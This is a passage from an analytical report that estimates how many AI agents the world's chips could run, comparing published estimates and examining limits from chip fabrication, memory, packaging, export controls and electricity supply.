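| Long context, prompt already cached | 60–580 | 60,000–580,000 | 60–580 million | 0.15–1.4% | 1.5–14 |
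| Long context, nothing cached | 150–1,500 | 150,000–1.5 million | 150 million–1.5 billion | 0.4–4% | 4–38 |
| Rough figure of 30 workers per Blackwell GPU | 80 | 80,000 | 80 million | 0.2% | 2 |

A thousand AI workers would need less than 0.01% of the world's chips, even if each needed as much computation as a human brain. A single large company could run a million workers, and the 480,000 H100-equivalents OpenAI had for inference in autumn 2025 would have been enough to do so in most of these cases. For a billion workers, unlike the smaller numbers, whether enough chips already exist depends on which assumption is used.

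The rough figure in the last row is close to the favourable end of the cached row. It is based partly on AA-AgentPerf, whose prompts average 27,000 tokens. A billion workers that always needed 128,000 tokens of context would therefore probably require more than 80 million H100-equivalents.

The table also overstates how many agents older chips can run, because it treats every H100-equivalent as equally good at running them. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Blackwell GPUs made up 50% of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but 73% of its estimated capacity to run agents. Google's TPU v7 contributed another 14% of the agent capacity. Chipmakers had sold about 32 million H100-equivalents by then, so Blackwell's half was roughly 6.7 million GPUs, enough for 200 million workers at 30 per GPU. If those workers are 73% of the total, all the world's chips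 together could have run about 270 million, compared with the 400 million we would get by applying Blackwell's rate to the whole stock.

If every chip sold by mid-2026 ran agents that could do knowledge work, there would be about 270 million AI workers. A billion would take nearly four times as many chips. The American share of the 270 million would be about 195 million, compared with 100 million knowledge workers in the country.

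Memory bandwidth offers a rough check on the long-context row. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips shipped, probably up to the end of 2025, can read 68 to 75 million TB a second from their HBM, which equals the bandwidth of 118,000 to 130,000 GB200 racks. If each rack could run 790 sessions with 128,000 tokens in the cache, the world's chips could run about 100 million sessions, or 35 to 390 million workers. The cached row gives nearly the same answer for the 20 million H100-equivalents of that date. This shows that older chips have about as much bandwidth relative to their computing power as Blackwell chips do, so they must be worse at running agents for other reasons, such as slower links and too little memory for large models.

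### Counts for one company

Early estimates started from the chips used to train a model, since the same chips could run copies of it afterward. In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that GPT-4's training hardware had performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 10¹² operations per token, the hardware could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. At METR's token rates, that output equals the work of about 30,000 to 320,000 people.

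Davidson expected ten times as many copies with each new generation, because a model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the data, needs about 100 times as much computing power to train but only ten times as much per token to run. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed in 2024 that better algorithms would keep the cost per token flat, and suggested perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. That year Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed by about 2027.

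Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was based instead on OpenAI's output of about 19 trillion tokens a day. That output equals 80 million workers at the rate based on human thinking speed, or 2.4 to 24 million at METR's rates. Epoch combined the two approaches to get its median estimate of 7 million workers.

Epoch thought its token estimate was roughly right because Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day. But a count of tokens processed can include input as well as the text the models generated. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter come from cached prompts. Google's mix of uses was different, but its total could be several times the number of tokens its models generated.

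Epoch's brain-based estimate for the same hardware is lower, at about 100,000, partly because it counts brains that run day and night. Those brains would do as much work as about 350,000 people working eight-hour days, which is close to the 400,000 at the bottom of Epoch's interval.

In Romeo Dean's April 2025 forecast for AI 2027, the leading company has about 15 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and uses 6% of them to run AI researchers. Dean imagines a specialised inference chip with the area of 60 H100s and 17.8 TB of HBM, which it can read at 720 TB a second. A ten-trillion-parameter model takes up 5 TB of this memory and Dean reserves 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for KV caches.

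He calculates that this is enough for 440 sessions of 20,000 tokens. But he assumes 250 layers with a width of 50,000 numbers, and storing full keys and values of that size at 4 bits would take about 250 GB per session, so only 44 sessions would fit. The forecast therefore needs a cache about ten times smaller than those dimensions suggest. This is realistic, since Kimi K2.6 (a much smaller model) needs only 0.7 GB for 20,000 tokens.

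Dean then works out how many fewer copies the company can run if it wants each one to be faster. With 440 sessions per chip, the chip has to read 16 TB for every step, so each session gets 45 tokens a second. A thousand chips can run 440,000 copies this way. If the company instead spreads one copy of the model over ten chips and serves only ten sessions, each gets 1,350 tokens a second, but the thousand chips run just 1,000 copies. Each copy is 30 times faster, but total output falls by a factor of 15, from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

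The forecast's summary describes a million copies running at 50 times human thinking speed, which is 500 words, or about 670 tokens, a second. Its detailed table for the last quarter of 2027 lists 600,000 copies writing 430 tokens a second. The summary therefore implies 2.6 times as much output as the table. Some of the difference may be because the table gives averages for the quarter, while the summary describes the end of the year.

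The output in the table totals 22 trillion tokens a day, only slightly more than Epoch's estimate for OpenAI in autumn 2025. At METR's rates, that would equal 3 to 28 million workers. But those rates are based on GPT-5, and a superintelligent system would presumably do more with each token.

A company that built AI able to do any remote job might not be limited to its own chips. It could earn so much from each chip that it would outbid nearly every other customer of the cloud providers. There is plenty of hardware to bid for, since Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Rival developers would bid too, but any chips they won would run their own AI. The world's stock of chips is therefore a better guide to the number of AI workers than one company's stock, unless a government or company worried about theft refuses to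 put its model on rented machines.

### Counts for the whole world

caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, used prices to convert chips into workers. In METR's software study, $80 of AI use at API prices (what developers charge outside software to use their models) matched about 13 hours of human labour, or roughly $6 an hour. Renting an H100 from Amazon cost about twice as much, so half an hour on an H100 would replace an hour of expert work. The 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2024 could then do the work of 8 million people at any moment, about 1% of the world's billion knowledge workers.

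Because the chips run 24 hours a day, those 8 million amount to 24 million AI workers doing eight-hour days, or six per H100-equivalent. The result depends heavily on the rental price. If an H100 cost half as much to rent, $6 would buy twice as much chip time and each chip would replace half as many people. Accounting for the seller's profit margin would raise the number of people each chip replaces, because only part of the $6 pays for chips.

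caseymilkweed also projected that falling inference costs would raise the figure to about 10% of knowledge workers in 2026 and 100% in 2027. The estimate above of 270 million AI workers in mid-2026 equals 90 million people working at any moment, or 9% of a billion. That supports the first step of the projection, although some of the agreement may be luck, because neither estimate is reliable to within a factor of ten.

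01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) shows how much the answer depends on the job. It starts with 6.8 million digital employees in March 2026, then says they could produce as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people because they work much faster. It makes no such adjustment for work in ordinary desktop software. On OSWorld, which tests that kind of work, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 72.7% of the tasks and people completed 72.4%, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

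Epoch's study of October 2026 counts memory. Li and Bye explain that HBM limits the production of AI chips, and Epoch AI found that four chip designers used more than 90% of the supply, by value, in 2025. The study takes the HBM that manufacturers ship from 2025 through 2027 and calculates how many GB300-equivalent GPUs it could supply:

**concurrent agents = GB300-equivalent GPUs × agents per GPU**

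The result is 33 to 171 million concurrent agents for frontier models and about 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Those 1.9 billion agents would match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers, more than twice the world's workforce.

NVIDIA reported 57.5 agents per GPU for the DeepSeek model in AA-AgentPerf. If Epoch used the same result, its figure of 1.9 billion agents implies about 33 million GB300-equivalents, or roughly 83 million H100-equivalents. The sales trend gives a somewhat higher number. Cumulative sales were 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and would reach 125 million two years later at 2.5-fold annual growth, with about 115 million of those sold in 2025 or later. A count based on memory could be lower because newer chips tend to do more arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM.

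Running 33 to 171 million frontier agents on 33 million GPUs works out to one to five agents per GPU, compared with 57 for DeepSeek. Outsiders can't test closed models on their own hardware, so for these Epoch AI presumably relied on the cost of an hour of agent time. Epoch lists "agent-hour costs" among the study's inputs, alongside HBM supply and serving benchmarks.

The design of DeepSeek V4 Pro explains part of the gap. It uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and according to NVIDIA its KV cache needs 90% less memory than the previous DeepSeek model's. With each session's cache a tenth of the size, the memory left after loading the parameters can hold ten times as many sessions.

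Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents, but this holds only for models of about this size and the expected supply of memory. A company willing to accept less capable agents could run more of them, for example by using DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which uses 13 billion parameters per token.

Li and Bye calculate that if 20% of the hardware served paying customers at current API prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Spread over a fifth of the 33 to 171 million frontier agents, running all year, this suggests a price of $9 to $92 per agent per hour. Epoch put a software engineer's pay at $50 to $100 an hour in 2025. An agent at the expensive end would be worth using only if it did more in an hour than a person does.

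### The same counts in one unit

Between October 2025 and October 2026, Epoch's figures rose from 7 million workers to the equivalent of 140 to 700 million. The later figure is larger because it covers about 170 times as much hardware. It implies only 2 to 9 workers per H100-equivalent (140 to 700 million workers spread over 83 million H100-equivalents), compared with 15 in the earlier estimate.

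| Count | Published figure | H100-equivalents | AI workers per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| caseymilkweed | 8 million workers at any moment | 4 million | 6 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | 7 million workers | 480,000 | 15 (interval 0.8–600) |
| AI 2027, last quarter of 2027 | 600,000 copies | 1 million | 3–28 |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | 33–171 million agents | About 83 million | 2–9 |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion agents | About 83 million | 97 by hours, 8–74 by tokens |

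Published estimates of the number of AI workers range from 600,000 to 1.9 billion, a factor of more than 3,000. When converted to workers per H100-equivalent, most of the central estimates fall between 2 and 30. Much of the disagreement comes from different chip counts and different definitions of a worker.

Of the remaining differences, model size and design have the largest effect in Epoch's 2026 study. The same hardware can run 11 to 58 times as many agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro as with frontier models. Context length can matter nearly as much, changing the number of agents by a factor of 40 in the calculations for Kimi K2.6. AI 2027 assumes a context of 20,000 tokens, which is short for an agent that has to keep track of a whole project.

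Hours make a smaller difference, since an agent that runs nonstop works 3 to 4.2 times as many hours as a person. Li and Bye adjust only for hours, so an agent that writes ten times faster counts the same in their total. Counting tokens accounts for speed, but it brings back the tenfold uncertainty about how many tokens a day's work takes. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the 1.9 billion agents are equivalent to 8 billion workers when counted by hours, and 600 million to 6 billion when counted by tokens.

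## What limits how many AI chips can be made?

If each Blackwell GPU can run roughly 30 AI workers, a billion workers would need about 80 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers sold around 12 million H100-equivalents in 2025, if sales followed the 2.5-fold growth trend. At that rate, making enough for a billion workers would take nearly seven years. Making chips faster would require more of several parts at once, and very few companies can make each part.

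### From wafer to rack

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators but pay other companies to make them. The processors come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to its customers' designs. Its factories, called fabs, print circuits onto 12-inch silicon discs called wafers, and each wafer yields dozens of usable processor pieces called dies. The industry calls these logic wafers to distinguish them from memory wafers. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes these machines, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

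Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the HBM. They stack dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers, and ship the stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the processor on its CoWoS packaging lines. A mistake at this stage is expensive because it ruins the processor and the memory as well as the package.

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold and that packaging starts about eight weeks before. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build the chips into racks, along with ordinary processors (CPUs), network switches and cooling. Rack assembly doesn't need the ultra-clean rooms of a chip fab, so it should be easier to expand. It could still run short of parts. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) expects shortages of CPUs as agents do more work that runs on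 them, such as browsing the web. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.)

The cost of the parts does little to limit production. Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs about $3,480 to make, while the H100, a similar chip with less memory, sold for $34,000 on release. Nvidia could pay several times the going price for a wafer and still make a profit.

### How much of each part AI used in 2025

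Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each part went into chips from the four largest American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon):

**share used by AI = (chips built × amount of the part per chip ÷ yield) ÷ world supply of the part**

To estimate how much of each input went into AI chips, Epoch started from its chip sales database, added chips that companies had built but not sold, and shifted the dates back by the weeks between production and sale. Total supply was harder to estimate because manufacturers publish few of the numbers. For logic, Epoch divided TSMC's revenue from its most advanced processes by the estimated price of a wafer, then scaled up for TSMC's roughly 90% share of the market. For CoWoS, it interpolated between analysts' year-end capacity estimates. It measured HBM in dollars, using Micron's estimate that the market was worth $18 billion in 2024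 and $35 billion in 2025. It then ran the calculation thousands of times with different plausible inputs to get a range for AI chips' share of each input.

| Part | Main makers | Spending for the four designers' chips, 2025 | Their share of world supply, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC | $7.0 billion | 10–12% |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $31.5 billion | About 90% |
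| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | $8.3 billion | About 90% |

The original study found that the four designers used over 90% of both CoWoS and HBM but only about 12% of advanced logic. The later methodology for the same data gives 87% for CoWoS, about 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. In both versions, AI used roughly 400,000 logic wafers, but the estimated total number of logic wafers is 3.2 to 3.5 million in the first and about 3.8 million in the second.

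Epoch concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits in 2025. A chip designer that wanted more logic wafers could try to outbid phone makers, but there were few other buyers to outbid for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or CoWoS packaging.

The evidence is stronger for packaging than for memory. Epoch compared AI's use of CoWoS with the capacity of the packaging lines, so a high share means that the lines were nearly full. For HBM it compared AI's purchases with total sales, and since little else uses HBM, AI's share would be high even in a glut. The better evidence of a memory shortage is that SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year. Logic did have room to spare at first, since CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were running at only about 70% of capacity in early 2025. (Names like "3-nanometre" identify generations of manufacturing process and no longer measure any particular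 feature.)

The shares also changed during the year, which the annual averages don't show. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity in the winter of 2024–25 but 84% by the last quarter of 2025, because TSMC had nearly doubled its capacity. Their share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025.

### If AI took every advanced wafer

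Suppose packaging and memory had been unlimited in 2025. If 12% of the advanced logic wafers yielded 12 million H100-equivalents, all of them would have yielded 100 million, about eight times as many. That would be enough for more than a billion AI workers at the rough rate. If the share was 10% instead, the ceiling would be ten times the actual output.

An eightfold increase is only three doublings, which would take a little over two years at the recent rate of growth. But the ceiling also rises as TSMC builds more fabs. Epoch's figures imply that world output of advanced wafers grew from 2.5 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025, although part of that increase came from using existing fabs more fully.

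Without advanced wafers, phone makers would have to go back to something like the 7-nanometre processors Apple used in 2019, and new laptops and servers would also get slower chips. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone uses more 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI chip designers combined. Phones still brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and CPUs, brought in 68%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

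AI companies couldn't use all these wafers for accelerators anyway. Their racks also need CPUs and networking chips, which come from the same fabs.

The limit is lower still for the newest chips. Most of the accelerators sold in 2025 used TSMC's 5-nanometre processes, but Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPU v7 use 3-nanometre wafers. The world made only about 1.4 million 3-nanometre wafers in 2025. If the 400,000 wafers used for AI had all been 3-nanometre, using the rest for AI too would have raised output about 3.5-fold rather than eightfold. A 3-nanometre wafer can hold more computing power, which would make up for some of the difference.

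### Logic wafers become scarce too

Spare logic capacity had run out by the end of 2025. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines have since run near or above their planned capacity, partly because the company has delayed maintenance. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that demand was about three times what the company could produce. In January 2026, he said that TSMC's wafer supply was the main bottleneck, ahead of electricity.

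TSMC can't respond quickly because a new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. The fabs running in 2026 depend on decisions made several years earlier, and TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. They had reason to be careful, because customers who feared shortages during the pandemic ordered the same chips twice, and manufacturers that expanded to fill those orders ended up with too much capacity. Wei has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. TSMC also reserves some capacity for customers with steadier demand, such as Apple, even when they pay less, so AI companies can't buy every wafer they are willing to pay for.

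It is less clear how much packaging still limits production. Analysts put CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and projected 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. In May 2026 CNAS quoted a SemiAnalysis description of packaging as "tight but easing". But a shortage of CoWoS had led analysts to cut their forecast for Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million. In July TSMC said packaging capacity was still short, according to Statementdog's transcript of its investor call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). In October its finance chief said demand for CoWoS remained strong, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

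TSMC is now expanding faster than it ever has. On the October call Wei said it had nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. It plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and another five or six abroad. It kept its 2026 investment budget at $60 to $64 billion, and analysts expect $75 to $90 billion in 2027. But the large additions to 3-nanometre capacity are still some way off:

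- A second fab in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027.
- An extra fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, should start in the first half of 2028.
- A second fab in Japan should start in 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

The 2-nanometre family should help sooner, because TSMC expects 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. But customers have already booked that capacity through 2028, and CNAS reports that they have also booked all of a fourth Arizona fab that TSMC hasn't started building.

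Every advanced fab also needs EUV machines, so ASML's output limits how quickly new fabs can start production. TSMC doesn't plan to adopt the next version, High-NA EUV, until 2030, when Wei expects it to be mature and cheap enough for mass production. Until then, TSMC will have to expand with its current type of machine.

### Will memory stay scarce until 2030?

SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has said the "current shortage could continue until 2030", according to CNAS. Micron's chief executive said in December 2025 that supply would fall well short of demand for the foreseeable future. Both companies benefit when customers believe this, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices, so these forecasts need to be checked against what factories can produce.

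Until recently, AI chip designers could get more memory by taking a larger share of the available HBM. Spending on HBM for the four designers' chips rose 2.6-fold between 2024 and 2025, from $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion. The HBM market grew only 1.9-fold. The rest of the increase came from the designers' share rising from 66% to 90%, a gain they can't repeat because only 10% of the market is left.

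Memory makers can still convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, but each gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of DRAM. The 288 GB of HBM in one B300 uses wafers that could have made roughly 860 to 1,150 GB of DRAM, enough for 54 to 72 laptops with 16 GB each. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025. Analysts expect the shortage to shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026, and Meta has decided to keep some old servers running longer.

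CNAS reports that AI already accounts for most DRAM demand, so diverting all the memory that now goes to phones, PCs and other products would less than double AI's supply. If AI's need for memory doubled every year from 2026 to 2030, it would grow 16-fold. Diversion could provide at most a doubling, so new factories and better memory would have to supply the remaining eightfold increase, or growth of 68% a year. If AI's need grew by 40% a year instead, output would have to grow by only about 18% a year. Improvements in memory density used to supply much of the industry's growth, but they have stalled over the past decade.

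The shortage will therefore probably last into 2028, because memory makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, and the fabs they started building in 2026 will open between 2028 and 2030. Whether it lasts until 2030 depends on demand. Demand doubling every year is not an extreme assumption, since Epoch AI found that the total HBM bandwidth shipped with AI chips grew more than fourfold a year, though faster memory explains part of that. Memory still seemed scarce in October 2026, when Samsung forecast that its quarterly operating profit would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

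But the memory industry has repeatedly built too much capacity in good years. CNAS notes that the industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and now has three, largely because such cycles bankrupted the others. If AI companies slowed their spending just as the new fabs opened, the shortage could end well before 2030.

### How fast chip output is growing

Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that the computing power sold was doubling every nine months, slower than its earlier figure of seven months. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of six to eight months for the earlier figure. The two figures are consistent because Emberson fitted a single trend to all quarterly sales since 2022. Sixfold growth in one year and 2.5-fold growth in each of the next two averages out to a doubling every seven months.

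The nine-month figure is the better guide to the next few years because a surge like the one that followed ChatGPT is unlikely to happen again. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July.

Even 2.5-fold growth may be hard to sustain. Spending on logic wafers for AI chips rose 2.3-fold between 2024 and 2025, so most of the recent growth in computing power seems to have come from using more wafers, with only a small gain per wafer. Some of those wafers were available because AI initially used a small share of advanced wafers. AI's use of packaging and memory can now grow only about as fast as factory capacity. World output of advanced wafers grew about 1.5-fold in 2025, and average CoWoS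 packaging capacity was on course to grow about 1.6-fold in 2026.

If the factories kept growing at that rate and chips didn't improve, computing power sold would grow about 1.6-fold a year. This is a useful low estimate, but it is probably too pessimistic, because the move to 3-nanometre wafers should give more computing power per wafer.

### Taiwan and export controls

TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and most of its fabs are in Taiwan. New plants will change this only slowly, since about 70% of those planned for the next few years are also in Taiwan. TSMC's first Arizona fab already makes 4-nanometre chips, and the company said in July that a further $100 billion investment there would include at least four more plants. It is also looking at sites in Texas and discussing using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, on the condition that TSMC runs it.

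If a war or blockade stopped production in Taiwan, the AI workers already running could continue, because the chips they run on are mostly in American data centres. But the number of chips would almost stop growing within a few months, then fall as old ones failed. Memory makers in South Korea could keep producing HBM, but they would have few places to send it, because TSMC packages nearly all of it. Intel might take over some of the packaging with its competing method, EMIB, but replacing the fabs would take years.

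Export controls affect who gets the chips more than how many there are. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, but it relaxed some limits later that year. The United States and several allies also control exports of EUV machines and HBM.

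China had about 10% of the world's AI computing power, including chips it makes itself, so it could have run at most about 27 million of the 270 million AI workers that the world's chips could support in mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power, so smugglers get a large number of chips past the export controls, but the controls still have a large effect.

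Buyers also stock up before new rules take effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before controls on HBM began. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks per chip, so that was enough for about 1.75 million such chips.

Sudden rule changes can leave finished chips unsold. Nvidia wrote off 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in 2025 and ended the year with around 700,000 H200s in stock, which it probably hoped to sell in China. Those H200s equalled about 6% of the computing power sold worldwide that year.

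CNAS argues that during a shortage every chip sold to China leaves one fewer for the United States and its allies. In March 2026 Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from H200s for China to Vera Rubin chips for American customers. The exchange isn't exactly one for one, because the H200's processor is made with an older process than Rubin's, and factory capacity for one can't always be used for the other. But both chips need HBM and CoWoS packaging.

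### When there could be enough chips

Enough chips for a million AI workers have existed for years. Even if each worker needed as much computation as a human brain, a million would take at most 3.3 million H100-equivalents, and the growth trend implies that chipmakers had sold about 8 million by the end of 2024.

The date when chips could support a billion AI workers depends on how much computing each worker needs and how fast chip production grows. The table starts from an estimated 40 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of September 2026 and a sales rate at that time of about 37 million a year.

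| What each worker needs | H100-equivalents for a billion workers | Sales grow 2.5-fold a year | Sales grow 1.6-fold a year | Sales stay flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough figure of 30 workers per Blackwell GPU | 80 million | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Short context | 20–200 million | Already passed to 2028 | Already passed to 2029 | Already passed to 2031 |
| Long context, prompt already cached | 60–580 million | 2027–2029 | 2027–2031 | 2027 to after 2040 |
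| Long context, nothing cached | 150 million–1.5 billion | 2028–2030 | 2028–2033 | 2029 to after 2040 |
| As much arithmetic as a brain | 560 million–3.3 billion | 2029–2031 | 2031–2034 | After 2040 |

The rough figure gives 2027 in every column because the existing stock is already half of what it requires. Adjusting for older chips, which run fewer agents, makes little difference. If the world's chips could run 270 million workers in mid-2026, growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring the total to a billion around the end of 2027. Epoch found that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold over the previous year, and at that rate the total would reach a billion in the spring of 2027.

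These dates assume that every chip runs AI workers, with none left for training, and that there is enough electricity and money to run them all. Chips also take about three months to install. In the last column, dates after 2040 mean "never", because chips would wear out before the stock got that large.

The later dates in the 2.5-fold column also require far more silicon than TSMC makes today. In 2025 each advanced wafer yielded about 30 H100-equivalents. For the stock to reach 580 million in 2029 on that trend, chipmakers would have to sell about 350 million in the final year. At 30 per wafer, that would take nearly 12 million wafers, three times the world's output of advanced wafers in 2025. Reaching 3.3 billion in 2031 would take about 17 times the 2025 output. If each worker needs that much computing, a billion workers will require much better chips or many more fabs.

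## Can the chips be powered and paid for, and how many are free to run workers?

The dates for a billion AI workers are based on the assumption that there will be enough electricity, money and free chips. Electricity is the easiest of these to quantify. A Blackwell GPU in a GB200 rack draws up to 1,200 watts. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of the server multiplies the power needed by 1.53, switches and other equipment outside the server by another 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses by another 1.4 at peak load. The combined factor is 2.44, which gives about 2.9 kilowatts per GPU, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

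At 30 workers per GPU, each AI worker needs just under 100 watts, day and night. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses energy at about the same rate. A million workers would need about 100 megawatts, and a billion about 100 gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of all AI data centres at about 30 GW in late 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. A billion workers would need a little over three times that capacity.

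Roughly estimated, 100 GW is about 3% of the electricity the world generates and about 1% of its generating capacity. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 GW is about 2.5% of China's average power generation, so China averages about 1,200 GW. Trisha Curtis, an energy consultant, told the Delaware Valley Journal that China has a third of the world's power generation, which puts the world's average at about 3,600 GW. Power plants could produce two or three times as much if they all ran at full capacity.

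| Assumption | Power for 1 million workers | Power for 1 billion workers | Share of world electricity for 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 workers per Blackwell GPU | 100 MW | 100 GW | 3% |
| Short context | 24–240 MW | 24–240 GW | 0.7–7% |
| Long context, prompt already cached | 70–700 MW | 70–700 GW | 2–20% |
| Long context, nothing cached | 180–1,800 MW | 180–1,800 GW | 5–50% |
| As much arithmetic as a brain | 700–4,000 MW | 700–4,000 GW | 19–110% |

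Every figure in the table assumes Blackwell's efficiency. Epoch AI finds that AI hardware gets about 40% more energy-efficient each year, and three years of improvement at that rate would cut each figure to just over a third of its value.

If 72% of the chips were in the United States, as with those shipped since 2022, a billion workers would need 72 GW there. Richter's *WHOOSH Goes Demand for Electricity. US Power Generation by Source in 2025* reports that American generation rose 3% in 2025 to a record 4,528 terawatt-hours, an average of 517 GW. The extra 72 GW would be 14% of that. Adding it would take nearly five years of growth at the 2025 rate, if data centres took all the new power. Few other countries could support a load that large. Even 30 GW would be about half of France's power generation and 90% of Britain's.

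### The dispute over power

Many analysts think electricity will run short before chips do. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. In June 2026, DIGITIMES's *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers* reported that more than 2,500 GW of renewable energy, storage and large-load projects were waiting for grid connections, and that buyers of gas turbines faced waits of up to five years.

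Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power will probably add months to construction, not years. American power supply barely grew for decades, but Epoch thinks this was because demand barely grew. Real electricity prices stayed roughly flat, and they would probably have risen if utilities had been unable to keep up. Epoch then looks for ways to supply 100 GW to AI in the United States by 2030, which is more than the 30 to 80 GW it expects AI to need.

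Gas is the largest source. GE Vernova plans to build 20 GW of turbines a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028, and Siemens plans 22 GW a year until 2027 and over 30 GW by 2028. Together that is roughly 250 GW from 2026 through 2030. But American customers account for only about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. If they get the same shares of the turbines, about 70 GW will go to the United States. Grid planners count on only about 80% of gas capacity at peak times, which leaves under 60 GW of dependable capacity for all American buyers, including AI companies. Mitsubishi Heavy, a third large maker, would add to this, but gas can reach 100 GW only if AI companies take turbines that other customers want.

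Buyers can certainly afford to pay more for generators and turbines. Analysts at Bernstein, cited in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, put these at about 6% of a data centre's cost, so paying double for them would raise the total by about 6%. But paying more only gets a buyer past the five-year queue if someone nearer the front sells their place or the buyer accepts a different machine. Epoch points to small turbines derived from jet engines, which can be running 18 to 24 months after the order, compared with 36 to 48 months for large efficient ones. The small turbines can cost over 50% more.

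A second source is spare capacity in the existing grid. Utilities build for the hottest afternoons of the year and have power to spare at most other times. Epoch relies on a Duke University study, which Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* also reports. According to the study, if data centres cut their annual consumption by just 0.25%, at the hours when the grid is most stretched, the grid could supply another 76 GW of data centres. A cut of 1% would make room for 126 GW. Losing 0.25% of an AI workforce's output would matter very little. Google has agreed to such arrangements in Indiana and Tennessee, but nobody has tried them at anything like 76 GW, and Epoch worries that the estimate is too optimistic. When PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed a version that could become compulsory, technology companies objected.

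At the 2024 rate of 40 GW a year, the United States would install 200 GW of solar in five years, which Epoch estimates might support only 40 GW of data centres.

Projects do have to queue for grid connections, but 2,500 GW is a poor measure of the shortage. The figure combines power plants applying to supply electricity with large users applying to draw it, and developers often apply for more connections than they intend to use. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the country has enough electricity but struggles to get it to the data centres. Epoch largely agrees, since it says a conventional solar project can take five to seven years to connect. They differ mainly over how many companies can avoid the queue.

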